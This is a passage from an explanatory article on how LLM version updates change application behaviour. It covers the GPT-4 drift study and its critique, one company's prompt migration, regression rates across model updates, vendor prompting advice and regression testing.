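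Several of these changes came from small differences in form. The June version put its yes-or-no answers in square brackets as requested, but capitalized the first letter. It also surrounded its programs with the markers that websites use to display code, so the output was not valid Python. The search agent worked better with the June version. In one case, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format that the agent's software required.

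Chen and colleagues also measured how much an instruction to reason step by step helped each version. They asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The table shows accuracy with and without the instruction.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Gain in points |
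|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | 56.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% | 20.6 |

The June version of GPT-4 usually did not follow the instruction and gave only a number. On GPT-3.5, the same instruction went from useless to helpful over those three months.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers took it to prove. A model can have an ability and not use it in response to a particular prompt. Most abilities come from the long initial training, which companies do not repeat for an update. The cheaper training that follows can easily change how a model responds.

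Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the test on prime numbers. The first version of the study used 500 primes and no composite numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the factors it needed to check but did not check them.

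Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from that revised test. This does not fully answer the objection, because they picked the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had made their test harder by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30. The happy-number results are better evidence of a real change, because the written steps clearly helped in March. But they also show a change in whether the model followed an instruction, and the June version might have done as well with a different prompt.

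The distinction matters little for an application that depends on the behaviour. Software that runs GPT-4's code directly would have failed nine times out of ten in June, even though the code had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about products built on a model. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had used GPT to build data interfaces. He told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that the whole application "starts misbehaving" when the behaviour changes unannounced.

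The distinction matters to anyone who has to repair the application. A few lines of software could remove the markers around the code, and a new prompt might restore the step-by-step reasoning, but neither would help if the model had lost the ability to write the code.

### How one company moved its prompts

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Tursio, adapted its prompts to new models. Tursio makes software that lets people search company databases in ordinary language. A language model converts each question into database operations such as filtering and sorting.

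Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down a year later, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.5-preview too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of the company's tests that each model passed.

| Model | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
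| GPT-4-32k | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% |

A failure rate of 2% or 3% is a serious problem for a product that answers thousands of questions a day. Each question requires an average of 33 language model calls. If each call had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 3% of questions would involve at least one error.

Both newer models sometimes left out sorting or grouping, invented column names, or omitted filters that the question implied. They also misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.1 tended to do only what the prompt stated. When asked about a trend "over time", for example, it did not put the results in date order. GPT-4.5-preview also sometimes wrote a message such as "could not find" where the software expected a database operation.

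OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 partly explains this. The company warned developers that the model followed explicit instructions more closely than its predecessors and was less likely to infer unstated rules. Tursio therefore spelled out in its new prompt the rules that the old model had inferred. The table compares the new prompt for extracting filters with the old one, which Tursio published in simplified form.

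| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Extract the filters | Extract the filters |
| Output format | Not stated | A list in square brackets, separated by commas |
| Column names | Underscores, no quotation marks | Underscores, no quotation marks |
| Columns and filters the question only implies | Not mentioned | Infer them, using the most similar question as a guide |
| Values | Not mentioned | Keep the user's words, apart from obvious typos |
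| No filters in the question | Not mentioned | Return an empty list |
| Examples | Included | Three, with the exact output |

Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The company then settled on a procedure for later models:

1. Run a set of 110 questions, drawn from customers' use of the software, on the new model.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind any failures.
3. Use the model company's prompting guide to decide what to change.
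4. Run the questions again, and repeat the rewriting until they all pass.
5. Run the regular tests of the application. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

The 110 questions range from simple requests to ones with implied filters or loose wording, and they include cases that earlier models had failed. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cuts the work to a couple of weeks. Some of the saving may have come from practice with earlier migrations.

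This is one company's report on its own product, and the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Tursio had adjusted the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so a new model could only match that score or fall below it. The company then adjusted the new prompts against the same tests. A fairer measure would use questions that nobody had looked at while rewriting the prompts. The tests also failed to catch a mistake in the new prompt, where two of the three examples specify records between 2018 and 2009, with the start and end years reversed.

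### What an average hides

A new version can score higher than the old one and still fail on cases the old one got right. Suppose the old version gets 80 of a developer's 100 test cases right. The new version gets 6 of those 80 wrong but gets 11 of the other 20 right, which raises the score to 85.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
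| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 6 regressions are 6% of all cases and 7.5% of those that used to work. Customers whose requests resemble those 6 will see the application get worse. Similarly, accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by about 4 percentage points between the two versions of GPT-4, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (October 2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted regressions across 23 models from six product lines, keeping the prompts the same throughout. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones from 2019 and 2020. The table gives results for the simpler of the two prompts.

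| Update | Agreement with humans, 2019 data | Agreement with humans, 2020 data | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 58.8% → 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
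| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |

The last column must show the share of all judgements that the older model got right and the newer one got wrong. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements only. But if GPT-5 Mini had got just 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements wrong, agreement would have fallen by at most 17 points, and it fell by 20 to 22. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

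The effect of an update also depended on the prompt, so a developer could not have predicted from one prompt how an update would affect results with the other. The second prompt had the model rate how well a passage answered a list of questions, and then turned the ratings into a grade. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini agreed with humans slightly more often than GPT-4o Mini did. Qwen3 8B did far worse than the version before it. Its agreement on the 2019 data was 15%, down from 48%, and the next version reached 56%.

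Some of the smaller regression rates may be random variation. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that the average scores barely changed, but they don't report how many individual judgements changed. They say they set the temperature to 0, but several of these models reject or ignore that setting.

To find out why the newer Gemini Flash models failed, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' reasoning for thousands of regressions. With the simpler prompt, 31% of the regressions came from giving too much weight to one keyword or detail, the most common fault, and 14% came from applying the criteria too rigidly, such as rejecting a useful passage because it lacked one minor point. With the question-based prompt, a third came from scoring slightly relevant passages as completely irrelevant, and in 18% the final score contradicted the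 model's sound reasoning. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 50 of the classifications by hand and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study.

### Predicting which cases will fail

If software could detect which requests were likely to get worse answers after an update, it could send those to a person or back to the old model. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals of this in six updates of small open-weight models. Some signals measured how confident the new model was in its answer, and others measured how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's.

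They scored each signal by how often it ranked a regression as riskier than a case that had not regressed, so guessing would score 0.5. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while changes in probability more often helped with harder maths and with programming. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

The signals also worked less well when the correct answers were unknown. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 across all the questions. A model's confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't correct them.

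Sending requests back to the old model can also undo improvements. In the example with 100 cases, suppose the software sends back the 10 riskiest. If those include 2 of the 6 regressions and 2 of the 11 gains, the score stays at 85. Sheng and Lu highlight three combinations of task and update where they tried this with 10% of requests, and only one had a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the test. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and an old model that is still running, and customers of a commercial service often have neither.

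### What the companies advise

Anthropic and OpenAI publish advice on adapting prompts to new models. They have tested their models widely, but they rarely publish the measurements behind the advice, and they have an interest in making upgrades look easy.

Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, but also lists two changes that can break existing software and several kinds of instructions that should be revised. Opus 5 writes longer answers by default, so an application may need a new instruction about length. It also checks its own work without being told to. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, older instructions such as "double-check your answer" add checks that use time and tokens without improving the result.

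Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* generally recommends asking current Claude models for a final check, but names Opus 5 as the exception. The table shows three cases where Anthropic's advice differs between recent models.

| Behaviour | Advice for one model | Advice for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking its own work | Fable 5: ask for regular checks on long tasks | Remove requests for checks |
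| Reporting progress to the user | Fable 5.1: ask for updates, because it writes few | Limit updates, because it writes many |
| Handing work to other agents | Fable 5: do so often | Do so only for large, independent tasks |

A company that uses Fable 5 for hard tasks and Opus 5 for routine ones may therefore need two versions of its prompt. Anthropic has nine prompting guides for its recent models, including one for each of the newest: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The listed differences for Opus 5.5 include how to handle prompts written for use with thinking turned off, an option the model no longer has. For Haiku 5.5, they include how closely chatbots follow the system prompt. Anthropic also tells developers to treat any technique that names a model as tested only on that model.

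Tursio made its prompts longer and more explicit for GPT-4.1, as OpenAI recommended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instead recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result and leave the model to choose the steps. It warns that old prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed the help, and that the extra instructions can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. OpenAI also tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new family of models to tune for.

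Anthropic similarly says that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work, and that one short request for brevity works as well as a list of habits to avoid. The company followed this advice in Claude Code, where it reports removing over 80% of the system prompt for its more advanced models (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026).

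Developers can shorten a prompt and still keep its requirements. If Tursio's database needs underscores in column names, a model can get that requirement only from the prompt or an example. Developers can most safely try removing instructions that tell the model how to work, such as a fixed sequence of steps.

### Whether better instruction following makes prompts portable

Recent models score much higher on tests of following instructions, so we might expect prompts to transfer between them more easily. If two models both do exactly what a prompt asks, a developer should be able to swap one for the other. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.8, and in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* it reports that Opus 4.8 performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.7.

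But following a prompt exactly produces what the developer wants only if the prompt states it. Opus 4.7 interprets prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did. According to Anthropic, it does not extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user did not make. Suppose a prompt says to give the first product's price in euros, but the developer wants every price in euros. Opus 4.6 might convert them all, so the developer would not notice that the prompt was incomplete. Opus 4.7 is more likely to convert only the first.

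Other prompts are overly emphatic because older models tended to underreact. A developer whose model often failed to use a search tool might have written "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so such wording can make them use the tool too often. It recommends plain wording such as "Use this tool when...".

A faulty instruction can also be harmless until a model obeys it. Developers sometimes tell a code-review model to report only serious problems, to avoid trivial complaints. Anthropic says that Opus 5 may take this literally and report fewer problems than the developer wants. Anthropic suggests asking for every problem and filtering the list afterwards.

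Contradictory instructions are another risk. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but may pause when there is a conflict between instruction files, which are text files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. For example, one file might require the agent to run every test before finishing, while another forbids tests that take more than a minute. An older model might have followed one file and ignored the other without mentioning it. A pause is more annoying in the short run, but it reveals a conflict that the developer should fix anyway.

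Literal interpretation doesn't explain every regression. GPT-4.5-preview broke Tursio's output format, and Gemini Flash gave scores that contradicted its own reasoning. A model that followed instructions better would have avoided at least the first error.

Better instruction following therefore probably makes complete and accurate prompts easier to move between models, while exposing the faults in prompts that relied on an older model's habits. The evidence for this is mostly the companies' own advice. Tursio could have tested it by also running the new prompts on GPT-4-32k. Passing every test there would have suggested that explicit prompts work across models, while failing some would have suggested that Tursio had merely fitted them to GPT-4.1. Any developer can run the same comparison while both models are still available.

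### Fixed versions and regression tests

Developers can keep unannounced model updates from changing their applications by requesting a fixed version of the model. The name "claude-opus-5", for example, always refers to the same version. The same prompt can still produce different responses.

This only delays the problem, because companies eventually shut down old versions, sometimes with as little notice as Tursio had for GPT-4.5-preview. By December 2026, Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, within 15 months of its release. Cloud companies offering the model set their own retirement dates. A developer who runs an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, but gives up the improvements in newer models.

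Before a model shutdown, developers have to find out which prompts still work. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* includes a checklist for deciding whether changing only the model and the prompts will be enough. Developers use it to check whether the software can accept the new model's name without other changes, and whether someone can identify and edit all the prompts involved. The second condition is harder to meet when prompts have accumulated over several years in different parts of a product's code.

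A regression test runs a fixed set of cases on both model versions and lists every case that used to pass and now fails. The set has to be large enough to include rare problems. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a random set of 110 cases has about a 33% chance of missing it, while a set of 300 has about a 5% chance. Developers can improve their chances of catching such faults by including past failures, as Tursio did.

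Random variation can look like a regression. Suppose an unchanged model passes each of 1,000 cases 95% of the time, independently from run to run. Between two runs, about 48 cases will go from passing to failing by chance. Developers should therefore run the old version twice to measure this variation. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5's answers to opinion surveys. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%, so most of that difference came from the update.

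Some failures after an upgrade come from token limits rather than the wording of the prompt. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models split text differently, and the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. A limit of 1,000 output tokens may hold about a quarter less text, so answers that used to fit can stop mid-sentence. Opus 5 also thinks by default, and its thinking counts towards the same limit. A developer who sees truncated answers might rewrite the prompt to ask for brevity when the application only needs a higher limit.
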